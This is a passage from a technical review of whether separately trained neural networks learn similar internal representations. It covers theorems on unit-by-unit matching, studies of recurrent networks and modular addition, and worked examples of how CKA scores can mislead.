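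*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) addresses training directly, again for linear networks. One case is gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. Gradient flow never changes the difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ, which measures the imbalance between the two layers' weights. In the example, this difference is zero for the original network, but the stretched network has an entry of −99.99. Gradient flow from tiny starting weights, where the difference is almost zero, can't reach the stretched solution. Small starting weights therefore have much the same effect as a weight penalty, but a network that starts with large, uneven weights keeps its imbalance.

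Actual training takes larger steps and uses small batches of examples. Ziyin and Chuang approximate the effect as a penalty on gradient size. Most solutions with the lowest training error don't match one another, but Ziyin and Chuang prove that this penalty selects solutions that do. Every hidden layer of one network then matches every hidden layer of the other, up to rotation and uniform scaling. The two networks can differ in width and depth, and can receive differently transformed versions of the same inputs, provided the transformations are invertible. With an ordinary weight penalty instead, the hidden layers depend on the form of the input, so networks that receive different versions need not match. This fits Braun and colleagues' finding that minimum-weight-norm solutions partly reflect the inputs.

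The proof does not rely on any of the three causes of convergence that Huh and colleagues proposed. However, the result is narrow because it requires the unpredictable part of the targets to be independent of the input, and it describes the minimum of an approximate objective without proving that training reaches it. The match also fails if the targets are transformed differently for the two networks.

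### What happens in nonlinear networks

No one has a complete list of solutions for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues tested specific changes to them. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLUs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, starting from small weights. Images of the same digit produced similar hidden activity. They then used optimization to reshape the activity for 1,024 training images until it formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted digit to stay the same for every training image.

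That requirement still allows the output probabilities to change, so in another test the researchers used changes that preserve the outputs exactly. They multiplied a unit's incoming weights by a constant and divided its outgoing weights by the same constant. They also added units with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, which altered the table of similarities but not the outputs. In other cases, they duplicated units and halved their outgoing weights, or added incoming weights that respond only to patterns absent from the training images.

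Across eight starting points, the results resembled those for linear networks. Without noise, none of the changes increased the test error. Noise in the weights harmed the rescaled networks and those with extra units more than the originals. Duplication did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. Noise in the images harmed only the networks with weights on patterns absent from training.

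These simulations show that a nonlinear network can produce the same behaviour with very different representations. They don't show that separate training runs produce such differences, because the experimenters created them after training. The networks trained from small initial weights had the orderly representations that the linear theory associates with small norms.

### What this means for linear and nonlinear features

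A linear target constrains the representation only slightly more than a nonlinear one does, unless something penalizes large or fragile weights. The contrast Lampinen and colleagues draw therefore depends on such a penalty, which they assume when they refer to natural representations.

The XOR example shows that the form of the penalty also matters. Excluding constant terms, the sum of the squared weights is 6 in both of the small XOR networks described earlier, A and B. A penalty on those weights alone is therefore the same for A and B, whose CKA is only 0.2, although this penalty determines the table of similarities for a linear task in a linear network. If the penalty also covers the constant terms, A's total rises to 9 and B's stays at 6, so B has the lower penalty and this particular source of variation is removed.

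Differences in representation that don't affect a network's current behaviour can still affect how it learns later. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares two sets of networks that produce the same images. One set comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly selecting variants, and the other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce those images. Their internal representations differ radically. In the Picbreeder network for a picture of a skull, changing one particular weight smoothly opens the mouth, while changing single weights in the trained copy tends to distort the image.

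Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested how such differences affect networks when training continues. For one task, the function y = |x|, they built some networks by hand so that a single weight controlled the slope on both sides of zero, and trained others from scratch. They then repeatedly trained each network towards a different slope and back, using only inputs of zero or more, and measured the error on negative inputs. The hand-built networks forgot much less of the original function, unless the new slope was too far from the old one. The Picbreeder networks showed a similar advantage on images. Networks with equal outputs can therefore behave differently after further training. But these experiments compared trained networks with hand-built or human-bred ones, so two networks trained in the ordinary way might still resemble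 each other.

### Computing on encrypted representations

Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case of the separation between function and representation. It is a method of encrypting data so that a computer can calculate with them without decrypting them. A simple version hides each bit by taking its XOR with a secret random bit. If a and b are the data and k and m the secret bits, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ m) = (a ⊕ b) ⊕ (k ⊕ m)

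The computer can therefore produce an encrypted XOR of a and b without knowing either, and someone who holds k and m can decrypt the result. This version handles only XOR, but full schemes can run any circuit of additions and multiplications. Lampinen and colleagues use them to show that a system can compute systematically even though none of its intermediate results is readable. If the secret bits change at random from one input to the next, a weighted sum of the encrypted bits predicts the data no better than chance, and comparing similarities between encrypted inputs reveals nothing about the data either.

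Lampinen and colleagues add that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that the extra computation such schemes need may push brains and trained networks towards simpler representations that are more alike. There is no evident reason for gradient descent to produce encryption, since it would take extra units and layers without reducing the error. The networks discussed here also compute their answer as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so at least the answer has to be in readable form at that layer. Encryption therefore shows that computation doesn't require readable representations, but it is hardly a realistic model of how two training runs differ.

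### Similar representations with different behaviour

Two networks can also have the same hidden activity but use it to compute different functions. In a linear network, changing only W₂ changes the function but not the hidden activity. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues found a milder form of this in an early study of trained transformers, *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* (2023). They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of ten. To predict a closing bracket, the transformer has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. They used five widths, from 16 to 256 units, with three runs at each.

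The researchers compared the keys and queries in the second layer's attention step across training runs. This step computes two vectors for each position, a query and a key, and passes information to that position from the positions whose keys best match its query. In these networks, the keys and queries encoded nesting depth, which the second layer used to find the matching bracket. Wider networks had more similar keys and queries by CKA, and Kornblith and colleagues had found the same effect of width in image classifiers. But on unfamiliar strings, including ones nested more deeply than any in training, wider networks predicted the same next bracket less often than narrower ones did.

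The result depended on the component and the score. During training, the similarity of a later part of the second layer followed the agreement in predictions more closely than the similarity of the keys and queries did. PWCCA and Procrustes distance also gave different results from CKA. The experiment shows that CKA can fail to track behaviour on new kinds of input, even when it is measured at a part of the network that matters to the algorithm. It used only three runs per width and a single artificial task, so it doesn't show how common this failure is.

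*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, a follow-up by the same group later in 2023, helps explain the result. The researchers simplified a network by keeping only the strongest directions of its keys and queries. Four dimensions were enough to preserve nearly all of its predictions on strings with familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the full network was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers. Directions with little variance can therefore be nearly irrelevant on familiar inputs but important on new ones, and CKA gives these directions little weight. The researchers found similar gaps in larger transformers trained on computer code, especially for predictions that required a precise rule, such as matching brackets.

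*Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* extends the question to a range of similarity scores by removing parts of networks and measuring the loss of performance. All the scores it tests respond more to changes in what a linear readout can extract from a layer than to changes in how well the network performs. The two can differ because later layers may not use the information that a linear readout can extract. CKA and Procrustes distance do better on average than versions of CCA.

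## Whether harder tasks leave more solutions or fewer

Lampinen and his co-authors found that networks trained on parity resembled each other less than networks trained on single bits. Park found that transformers became more alike as they took on more tasks. *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, 2021) gives the reasoning behind both results. A complex task may allow several algorithms, which would make trained networks more varied. But it also places more constraints on a network, which could leave only one solution.

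### The contravariance principle

In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins named the second expectation the contravariance principle. They argue that networks of a fixed size can solve an easy task in very different ways but must solve a hard task in similar ways. They used this to explain why networks trained on demanding tasks, such as recognizing objects, come to resemble the brain. They also advised neuroscientists to test models on rich, natural tasks, because simple laboratory tasks have too many solutions.

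Adding a task can remove solutions, as the small XOR networks from earlier show. Suppose the network must also output whether both bits are on. Network A already has a unit for this. Network B cannot do it, because its units respond to "only X" and "only Y", so 00 and 11 produce the same hidden pattern. The added task rules out B, although XOR itself is as nonlinear as before.

Cao and Yamins did not formally define "hard" or "close together". Yamins and Aran Nayebi give definitions and proofs in *Contravariance Theory* (August 2026). An earlier result by Nayebi guaranteed only that some invertible map connects two minimal systems that do equally well on the same tasks. The new theorems specify the kind of map.

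### When a linear match forces a unit-by-unit match

Yamins and Nayebi compare the weighted sums that units compute before they apply the ReLU. Write z_A(x) for the list of these sums at one layer of the first network on input x, and z_B(x) for the second network. The layers have *weak alignment* if

z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a

for every input, where T is a matrix that never sends two different points to the same place and a is a fixed shift. When both layers have the same width, this is linear equivalence. They have *strong alignment* if each unit in one network has its own partner in the other whose sum is a constant multiple of its own. Strong alignment is close to the strictest standard for shared structure, the same units up to reordering.

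Weak alignment at a single layer doesn't imply strong alignment, since one network's sums could be a rotated version of the other's. By the *weak-strong theorem*, weak alignment does imply strong alignment when two neighbouring layers both have it, at least for the units that matter to the task.

An *axis* is the direction in the layer's activity that belongs to one unit. A ReLU axis counts as *used* if the unit's sum is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and the next layer gives the unit a nonzero weight. A unit whose sum is positive for every input passes that sum along unchanged, and the surrounding weights could have the same effect.

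The proof uses the corner in the ReLU's graph. Where a unit's sum crosses zero, the slope of its output changes abruptly, and this kink carries over to the next layer. If the next layers of the two networks have weak alignment, a kink in one must appear in the other for the same inputs, because the map T cannot smooth it out. Some unit in the second network must therefore have a sum that is zero at those same inputs. Since the current layers also have weak alignment, both sums are linear functions of the same coordinates, and two such functions that are zero at the same inputs are multiples of each other. For softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU, the proof uses curvature instead of kinks.

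Difficulty enters through the number of axes that a task requires. Let m be the smallest number of used axes at this layer with which any network of the given architecture can reach a loss of at most ε. If network A reaches that loss and its layer has d units, then

share of A's units with an exact partner in B ≥ m/d

If a task requires a layer of 100 units to use at least 60 axes, at least 60 of the units are guaranteed to have partners. All 100 are guaranteed partners only if the task requires all 100 axes.

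Real networks never match exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version that allows for alignment errors. The guaranteed share of approximate partners is m/d minus a penalty that grows with the square of the errors at the two layers. They don't calculate the constant in this penalty for any actual architecture, so the bound doesn't yet predict how many units should match in networks such as the image classifiers of Li and colleagues.

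### How a match at the output spreads backwards

The weak-strong theorem assumes that the networks match linearly at two layers, while the *zippering theorem* assumes this only at the last layer compared. If the sums at that layer match linearly, then each unit of one network in the layer before it is paired with a unit of the other. This pairing is itself a linear match, so the same argument applies to the layer before that, and so on towards the input.

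The main condition is that every layer is *minimal*. For ReLU networks, this means that each unit creates its own kink that affects the next layer, that no two units in the layer have sums that are positive or negative multiples of each other, and that no group of units can cancel down to a linear function. A unit deep in a network can have several kinks in different regions of the input, so the proof also assumes that all the kinks of one unit match kinks of a single unit in the other network, and that a unit's kinks together determine it completely.

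Yamins and Nayebi show that the exceptions occupy so little of the space of possible weights that weights drawn at random from a smooth distribution would almost never land there. Training does not draw weights that way, so it could still favour the exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it should, but they leave the question open.

The guarantee can be fragile in its approximate version. If e is the mismatch at the last layer, the share of units without a good partner some layers earlier is at most proportional to e² times the square of an amplification factor for each layer in between. With a factor of 2 at each of five layers, e² is multiplied by 1,024. We might then be able to infer little about the early layers from a small mismatch at the output.

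*Zippering* takes its name from a pattern that Thobani and colleagues observed in 2025 in image classifiers trained from different random starts. A linear map converted one network's sums into the other's quite well at each layer, but the match was much worse after the ReLU, then recovered at the next layer's sums. Invertible weights would have kept all the differences that the ReLU introduced, so the next layer's weights must have discarded much of what was specific to one run. This supports the idea that the task constrains part of each layer, but it doesn't establish that the networks satisfy the theorem's conditions.

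Strong alignment doesn't guarantee a high CKA score, because a network can contain several copies of the same unit. Yamins and Nayebi give an example with two uncorrelated features of equal variance. One network has M copies of the unit for the first feature and one copy for the second, and the other network has the reverse. Each divides the outgoing weights among the copies, so the outputs are identical, and an exact invertible linear map connects the hidden layers. Yet

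CKA = 2M / (M² + 1)

which is 1 for M = 1, about 0.20 for M = 10 and about 0.02 for M = 100. RSA has the same weakness. Counting each distinct axis once restores a perfect score, but this requires finding out which units are duplicates. The implication does hold in the other direction: a linear CKA close to 1 means that the two clouds of activity nearly coincide after a rotation and a uniform rescaling.

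### Why the theorems do not cover the XOR networks

Networks A and B each have two ReLU units and give the same answers, but no affine map (a linear map plus a shift) connects their hidden layers. No affine map connects them before the ReLU either, because A's sums depend only on X + Y and B's only on X − Y. This example could contradict the zippering theorem, under which a match at the output implies a match in the hidden layer. It doesn't contradict the weak-strong theorem, which applies only when the hidden layers already match linearly.

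A and B fail the theorem's minimality condition. A's two sums, 1 − X − Y and X + Y − 1, are negatives of each other, and so are B's, X − Y and Y − X. The definition of a minimal ReLU layer rules out such pairs because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, so one unit can be replaced by the other plus a linear term. But A and B have no direct connection from input to output to supply that term, so neither network can lose a unit. A network can therefore be the smallest that solves a task without being minimal in the theorem's sense.

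Opposite pairs are not the whole explanation, because other two-unit networks solve XOR without them:

D: ReLU(X+Y) − 2·ReLU(X+Y−1)

E: 1 − ReLU(X−Y+1) + 2·ReLU(X−Y)

Neither D nor E has sums that are multiples of each other or that cancel. But D gives the inputs 01 and 10 the same hidden pattern and separates 00 from 11, while E does the opposite, so no function can compute either network's hidden patterns from the other's.

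D and E lack a continuous range of inputs. The definitions of a used axis and of a minimal layer both require the inputs to fill a patch around the boundary where a unit switches on, so that the kink is visible from both sides. Four isolated points don't fill a patch, and the kinks can lie anywhere between them. If the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, the networks' outputs no longer match, so the theorem doesn't apply. At the midpoint, where X and Y are both ½, A and D output 1 while B and E output 0.

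Parity of 32-bit strings and, strictly speaking, a finite set of photographs have the same problem. To apply the theorem to image classifiers, one has to assume that the classifiers also agree on images between those photographs.

The theorems also have little bearing on the parity experiments because the networks were much larger than the task required. Parity is hard in the sense that it is highly nonlinear, but one hidden layer is enough to compute four-bit parity, and Lampinen and colleagues' networks had four hidden layers. The remaining layers could simply pass values along, with every unit always on. Since the computation could take place in any of the four layers, no particular layer requires any used axes. By the definition above, m is therefore zero at every layer, and so is the guaranteed share of matching units.

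It is unclear whether large modern networks are closer to the theorem's ideal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that tasks often require a moderate or high share of a layer's units. Image classifiers are narrow compared with the variety of images they must sort, and language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that they use the extra capacity. This evidence is indirect, because the required share, m, can be low even when a trained network uses every unit in a layer, if another layer could do the same work. Yamins and Nayebi suggest measuring m by narrowing one layer and retraining, or by removing units until performance falls.

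For transformers, they find that the unit-by-unit result can hold inside the attention and feed-forward parts of each block. In the residual stream, the running sum of the blocks' outputs, only the linear match carries over. A search for matching units in the residual stream could therefore fail even if the units inside the blocks matched.

### How much solutions vary in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks offer a more direct test, because researchers have trained hundreds of them on small tasks from neuroscience. Turner and colleagues trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses and must produce a third after the same interval. Some networks timed both intervals by going through the same sequence of activity patterns twice. Others used separate sequences, and in one of these the activity ran in an almost closed loop.

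Networks that behaved alike on the intervals they were trained on often behaved differently on longer ones. The researchers reduced each network to a diagram of its main states and the transitions between them. The 400 networks trained on each task produced only a few different diagrams. For the interval task, most networks had one of four types of diagram.

In earlier work on thousands of recurrent networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the geometry of the networks' activity varied with architecture, while the underlying dynamics were largely universal. Turner and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with their own results to the tasks they chose and their use of unfamiliar inputs.

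In *Measuring and controlling solution degeneracy across task-trained recurrent neural networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as a task gets harder. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks and compared runs by their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, their dynamics and their weights. More complex tasks made the dynamics more alike across runs and the weights less alike, with mixed effects on behaviour. Larger networks were more alike in all three respects.

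The result for dynamics supports the contravariance principle. However, one of the main ways Huang and colleagues made a task more complex was to add parallel channels, for example by making a network remember more bits at once. This is more like adding tasks than moving from one bit to a parity. The finding on size also fits poorly with an explanation based on minimal networks, since larger networks have more room for redundant units but varied less.

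The wider spread in weights need not mean a wider spread in computation. Some changes to the weights, such as reordering the units, don't affect the dynamics, though a careful comparison can account for some of these changes. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in networks whose learning is governed by the dot products among four weight vectors. Only some of these dot products affect a network's current activity and output. Two networks that match on those but differ in the rest behave identically until they start training on a new task, and then diverge.

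Some features of a solution may also be more constrained than others. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks had to switch between rhythms of different speeds. The group of units that produced the slowest rhythm stayed relatively independent of the others in most runs, while other parts of the internal structure varied.

### Solutions that training does not find

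A task can have many solutions even if training always produces the same one. *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) demonstrated this with a task in which the network receives two noisy signals and must keep a running total of whichever one a cue selects. Qian and Pehlevan trained ten networks at each of four scales of starting weights. All 40 learned the same solution, which stores the total as a position along a line of nearly stable states, with one line for each cue.

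The researchers then trained a new network with an added penalty for resembling an earlier one. CKA and RSA would not work as the penalty because a network could keep a full copy of the old solution and lower its score by adding a large amount of irrelevant activity. For instance, if the old solution is one signal, and the new network keeps it but adds an unrelated signal with ten times the amplitude, CKA falls to about 0.01 even though the network still solves the task the same way.

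They therefore penalized the new network according to how well a linear map could predict the old network's activity from the new network's. Adding noise doesn't avoid this penalty, because a linear map could still easily predict the old activity from a hidden copy of the old solution. Before applying the penalty, they removed the part of the activity that directly produces the output, since any successful network must share it.

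The new networks solved the task with oscillations instead of stable states, and a linear readout recovered the unselected signal from them much less reliably. Repeating the procedure with penalties for both earlier solutions produced a third network. The method also found new solutions to two other tasks, and some of them did better than the standard ones under difficult or unfamiliar conditions. The 40 ordinary runs therefore agreed at least partly because of a bias in the training method, and their agreement could not have shown that the task had only one solution.

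*Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, examines which preferences select which solutions. The task is simple enough that much of the analysis is exact. A linear recurrent network receives a number and must output it after a delay τ, and its output at all other times doesn't matter.

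If the network must keep its weights small, the best solution holds the number in a single persistent pattern of activity. Gradient descent from small starting weights also finds such a solution. If the network must instead keep its total activity low, it does better to pass a faint signal along a chain of patterns that amplifies it just in time for the output. Total activity in a network of N units is at least τ/N, and long chains come within a constant factor of this bound. But amplifying the signal requires large weights. In a simplified model with a chain of m patterns, the activity penalty is about τ/m and the weight penalty about m³/τ². If λ is the importance given to small weights, the chain length that best balances the two penalties is proportional to τ^(3/4)/λ^(1/4).

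Robustness to noise is a third pressure, and it pushes the network away from chains that use very little activity, because they amplify noise as well as the signal. In feedforward linear networks, by contrast, Braun and colleagues had found that noise in the weights singles out solutions with small hidden activity, so robustness and low activity were compatible there.

This memory task is about as easy as a task can be, and its solutions range from one persistent pattern to a chain through the whole network. The contravariance principle predicts this kind of variety, but ordinary training would reveal almost none of it. Comparing separate runs can therefore underestimate how many solutions an easy task has, and make the solutions to harder tasks look more varied than they are compared with those to easy tasks.

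### Modular addition and group multiplication

For a few small tasks, researchers have worked out in detail how trained networks compute the answer. The best-studied is modular addition, which adds two numbers a and b and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, as a clock does with hours. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed that a small transformer trained on this task places the numbers around circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The network then uses the identity

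cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and its counterpart for sines to find the angle of the sum. It gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is correct. Adding the scores from several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out.

For p = 113, the value in that study, there are 56 distinct frequencies. The main network used five, and there are about 3.8 million ways to pick five from 56. The choice strongly affects CKA because circles with different frequencies are uncorrelated across the p numbers. Two networks that each use five equally strong circles have a CKA of 0.2 if they share one frequency and 0 if they share none. If each network's frequencies are picked at random, the average CKA is about 0.09. Yet both networks follow the same procedure, and the same formula could describe both with only the list of frequencies changed.

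*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found a larger difference between networks. Some used the procedure above, which the paper calls the Clock. Others, the Pizzas, averaged the positions of a and b on each circle. The average lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(a+b)/2, and doubling that angle gives the angle of the sum. The resulting score is roughly

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

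The first factor is close to zero when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. That frequency then contributes little, and other frequencies must make up for it. In a Clock, the strength of the answer does not depend on a − b, so testing for this dependence can distinguish a Clock from a Pizza. Zhong and colleagues found that networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, while those with fixed, uniform attention tended to learn the Pizza. Small changes in settings or starting weights could change which procedure a network learned, and some networks ran several in parallel.

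McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that in both, each group of units with the same frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network finds the one candidate common to all the sets. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others. On this account, the Clock and the Pizza share an overall plan but differ in the arithmetic used to carry out a step, so whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on the level of detail.

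*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the analysis to groups, which are sets with a rule for combining two elements, such as the reorderings of five objects. Mathematicians can represent each element a by a matrix ρ(a), so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. According to the paper, the networks learn such matrices and score each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹, which is largest when c is the correct combination of a and b. A group has several sets of these matrices, and separate runs learned different ones, in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a family of algorithms, but that which one a given run learns is largely arbitrary.

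Researchers dispute even this account of the family. In 2024, Stander and colleagues examined similar networks and explained them by how the group divides into subsets called cosets, without the matrix products. These tasks offer good evidence that runs can share a general procedure without their activity being linearly equivalent.

### What "harder" and "more solutions" can mean

The studies that seem to conflict made their tasks harder in different ways.

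| Source | What makes the task harder | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues | Each feature is more nonlinear | Lower by RSA |
| Park | The network learns more tasks on the same inputs | Higher by CKA |
| Huang and colleagues | More channels at once, among other changes | Higher for dynamics, lower for weights |
| Yamins and Nayebi (theorem) | The task requires more of a layer's units | More units have a guaranteed match |

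Making a single feature more nonlinear adds ways to compute it. The number of ways to build parity from two-input XORs grows quickly with the number of bits, and nothing in the task favours one over another. Requiring more features from the same inputs removes options, because one hidden layer has to support them all. For example, network B was ruled out when the task also required reporting "both bits are on". A task such as recognizing thousands of kinds of objects is hard in both ways, and neither argument alone shows which effect is stronger.

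Network size also matters. The theorems are strongest for networks without spare units, but both Huang and colleagues and Kornblith and colleagues found that larger networks were more alike. One possible explanation is that wide networks contain the same mixture of solutions, which makes them look alike even though each solution is optional. They would then be similar because they have room for every solution, rather than because only one is possible. Removing units could help distinguish these explanations. A network that contains a mixture should keep working after it loses all the units for one solution, while a network with a single forced solution should not.

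"More solutions" can also mean either a larger number of solutions or solutions that differ more from one another. Modular addition has millions of solutions that differ only in their frequencies, and perhaps two that differ in how they do the arithmetic. The XOR networks A and B are only two solutions, but no map connects them. The contravariance principle is about how much solutions differ, while counting the ways to build parity measures how many there are. A harder feature could have many more solutions that are, on average, no less alike.

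Separating these meanings resolves much of the disagreement. The remaining question is whether greater nonlinearity makes runs diverge from one another even when the task requires most of the network's capacity.

### An experiment that would decide between the views

None of these studies varies nonlinearity and total demand independently. An experiment could do so by training networks to compute features of the same input bits. Each feature would depend on one to perhaps six bits, and each network would compute between one and several dozen features. For each combination, the experimenters would find the narrowest network that reliably learns the task, then train many networks at that width and at several multiples of it, all to the same accuracy.

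Researchers would first average out the activity due to irrelevant bits. They would then fit linear maps between runs in both directions, using activity from before and after the ReLU, and group together the runs that map well onto each other. The number of groups would show how many solutions there are, and the quality of the best map between groups would show how different those solutions are. Penalizing similarity to earlier runs, as Qian and Pehlevan did, would reveal solutions that ordinary training misses.

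If Lampinen and Hermann's explanation is right, runs should become less alike as the number of bits per feature rises, even when the narrowest networks have many features to compute. The contravariance principle predicts that this effect will shrink as the number of features grows, and disappear when nearly every unit is necessary. If runs diverge only in networks with spare capacity, the parity results reflect that capacity more than nonlinearity.

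A second version should replace the bits with continuous numbers and the parities with smooth nonlinear functions, so that the inputs fill the patches that the theorems require. If runs with nearly identical outputs and few spare units still had hidden layers that no linear map could connect, then either training would be finding exceptions that the zippering theorem excludes, or small errors would be amplified too much for the theorem to matter in practice.

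## What a high or low CKA score shows

Researchers usually measure CKA on a few thousand inputs, and small samples can inflate the score (see the next section). Even with unlimited inputs, CKA would depend mostly on the directions of greatest variance, and two networks could get a high score without sharing a hard feature, or a low score while computing the same thing.

### A score of 0.97 without a shared hard feature

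Suppose two networks share one direction of activity that holds 50% of the variance in each, such as the direction for an easy feature. Each network also spends 5% of its variance on a step towards a hard feature, but the steps differ. For four-bit parity, one network might hold W⊕X and the other W⊕Y, which are uncorrelated. The remaining 45% of each network's variance lies in 45 private directions of 1% each, meaning directions that are uncorrelated with everything in the other network. Only the shared direction adds to the numerator of CKA:

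CKA = 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.05² + 45 × 0.01²) = 0.25 / 0.257 ≈ 0.97

The networks' representations of the hard feature have nothing in common, and half of their variance is not shared. Removing the shared direction from both networks reduces CKA to 0. The figures are illustrative, but 50% and 5% are close to the shares Lampinen and colleagues measured for bit A and parity.

Now suppose the two networks take the same step towards the hard feature, so they also share the 5% direction. The table shows how much each score changes, with both networks scaled to the same overall size.

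| Score | Hard step private | Hard step shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.973 | 0.982 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Variance that linear regression predicts | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 is a match, 2 the maximum) | 1.0 | 0.9 |

CKA rises by only 0.01, which few studies would notice. The other scores don't isolate the hard step either, but they show that the networks differ a good deal. CKA can be high even when the shared direction holds less than half the variance. If it holds 20% and each network has 80 private directions with 1% each, CKA is still 0.83.

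*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) gives an interpretation of CKA that explains this behaviour. Linear CKA is the agreement between two networks' readouts of the same random target, averaged over targets and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A target is one number for each input, and a readout is a weighted sum of a network's units, trained to follow the target with a penalty on large weights. For centered activity X and target z, the best readout under the paper's objective is proportional to XXᵀz. The table of similarities XXᵀ multiplies the target's component along each principal direction by that direction's variance.

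In the example, the shared direction accounts for 97% of the average squared size of these readouts. The penalty on weights makes both readouts look mostly like the easy feature, so on average they agree. But an average over random targets reveals little about one particular target, such as parity. Harvey and colleagues also define a best case and a worst case over all targets. Here, the readouts agree fully if the target is the shared feature and not at all if it is one network's private step.

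High scores can also have less to do with training than they seem to. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) compared three networks of the same design: one trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained to memorize random labels for the same images, and one left untrained. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, even though their filters looked very different and were not equally useful for classification. This may be because early layers pass on much of the variation in the images whatever their filters. Davari and colleagues also cite Nguyen and colleagues, who traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant images.

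### Low scores without a difference in function

Irrelevant activity can also produce a low score, which is why Qian and Pehlevan did not use CKA as their similarity penalty. The appendix to their 2025 paper works out how far the score can fall. One network's activity consists of k signals, recorded on P inputs. The other network contains an exact, rotated copy of those signals, and its remaining units carry strong random noise. If there are many noisy units, the noise patterns for any two inputs are nearly perpendicular and about equally long. The second network's table of similarities is then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, as if each input resembled only itself. If K is the first network's table,

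CKA ≈ tr(K) / ( ‖K‖ · √P ) ≤ √(k/P)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The inequality holds because K has only k directions with any variance. For ten signals and 10,000 inputs, CKA is at most about 0.03, although a linear map from the noisy network recovers the other network's activity perfectly.

Noisy units lower CKA even with unlimited data. If the k signals each have a variance of 1 and d noisy units each have a variance of σ², CKA approaches √(k/(k + dσ⁴)) as the number of inputs grows. With ten signals and 1,000 noisy units, all with a variance of 1, that limit is about 0.10.

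A few unusual inputs can have the same effect. Davari and colleagues take a set of activity patterns, make a copy, and shift some of the patterns in the copy by the same amount in the same direction. As the shift grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

ρ/(1−ρ) × ‖m‖² / (average of ‖x‖²) × √D

Here x is a centered activity pattern in the original, ρ is the fraction of inputs in the smaller of the two groups (shifted and unshifted), and m is that group's average pattern. D is the *participation ratio*, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which estimates how many directions the variance effectively occupies. As the shift grows, the direction separating the two groups comes to hold almost all the copy's variance. CKA then depends only on how far the original activity already separated them.

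For a single shifted input out of 10,000, with a pattern of average size and D equal to 10, the limit is about 0.0003. The networks represent the other 9,999 inputs identically. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the shift, the shift doesn't change that layer's output either.

Davari and colleagues tried this on a convolutional network of the same design as Kornblith and colleagues'. They took the activity for 10,000 training images in the last layer before the output, found the boundaries that best separated the ten classes, and moved the points for one class in a direction that crossed none of them. CKA between the original and altered activity fell quickly towards 0, although the same linear classifier sorted both with over 90% accuracy. Moving the point for a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but only when they moved it much further.

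CKA with an RBF kernel was also vulnerable in artificial data made up of two separate clouds of 10,000 points each. Moving one whole cloud soon brought both linear and RBF CKA below 0.2. An RBF kernel narrow enough to compare only close neighbours was unaffected, but Kornblith and colleagues had found such kernels much worse at matching layers.

### Changing CKA in a trained network

The shifts above were edits to recorded activity. Davari and colleagues also retrained whole networks to change their CKA scores while preserving their behaviour. They worked with the *CKA map*, a grid of the scores between every pair of layers in one network, which researchers often use to describe how an architecture processes its input. One term in the training objective moved the map towards a chosen target, and a second kept the outputs close to those of the original network. During training, they gave the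 second term more weight whenever accuracy on held-out images dropped too far.

The original network classified 85.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The table gives the accuracy after retraining towards three different maps.

| Target | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| High similarity between first and last layers | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| High similarity between all layers | 85.5% | 85.4% |
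| Low similarity between all layers | 85.4% | 84.3% |

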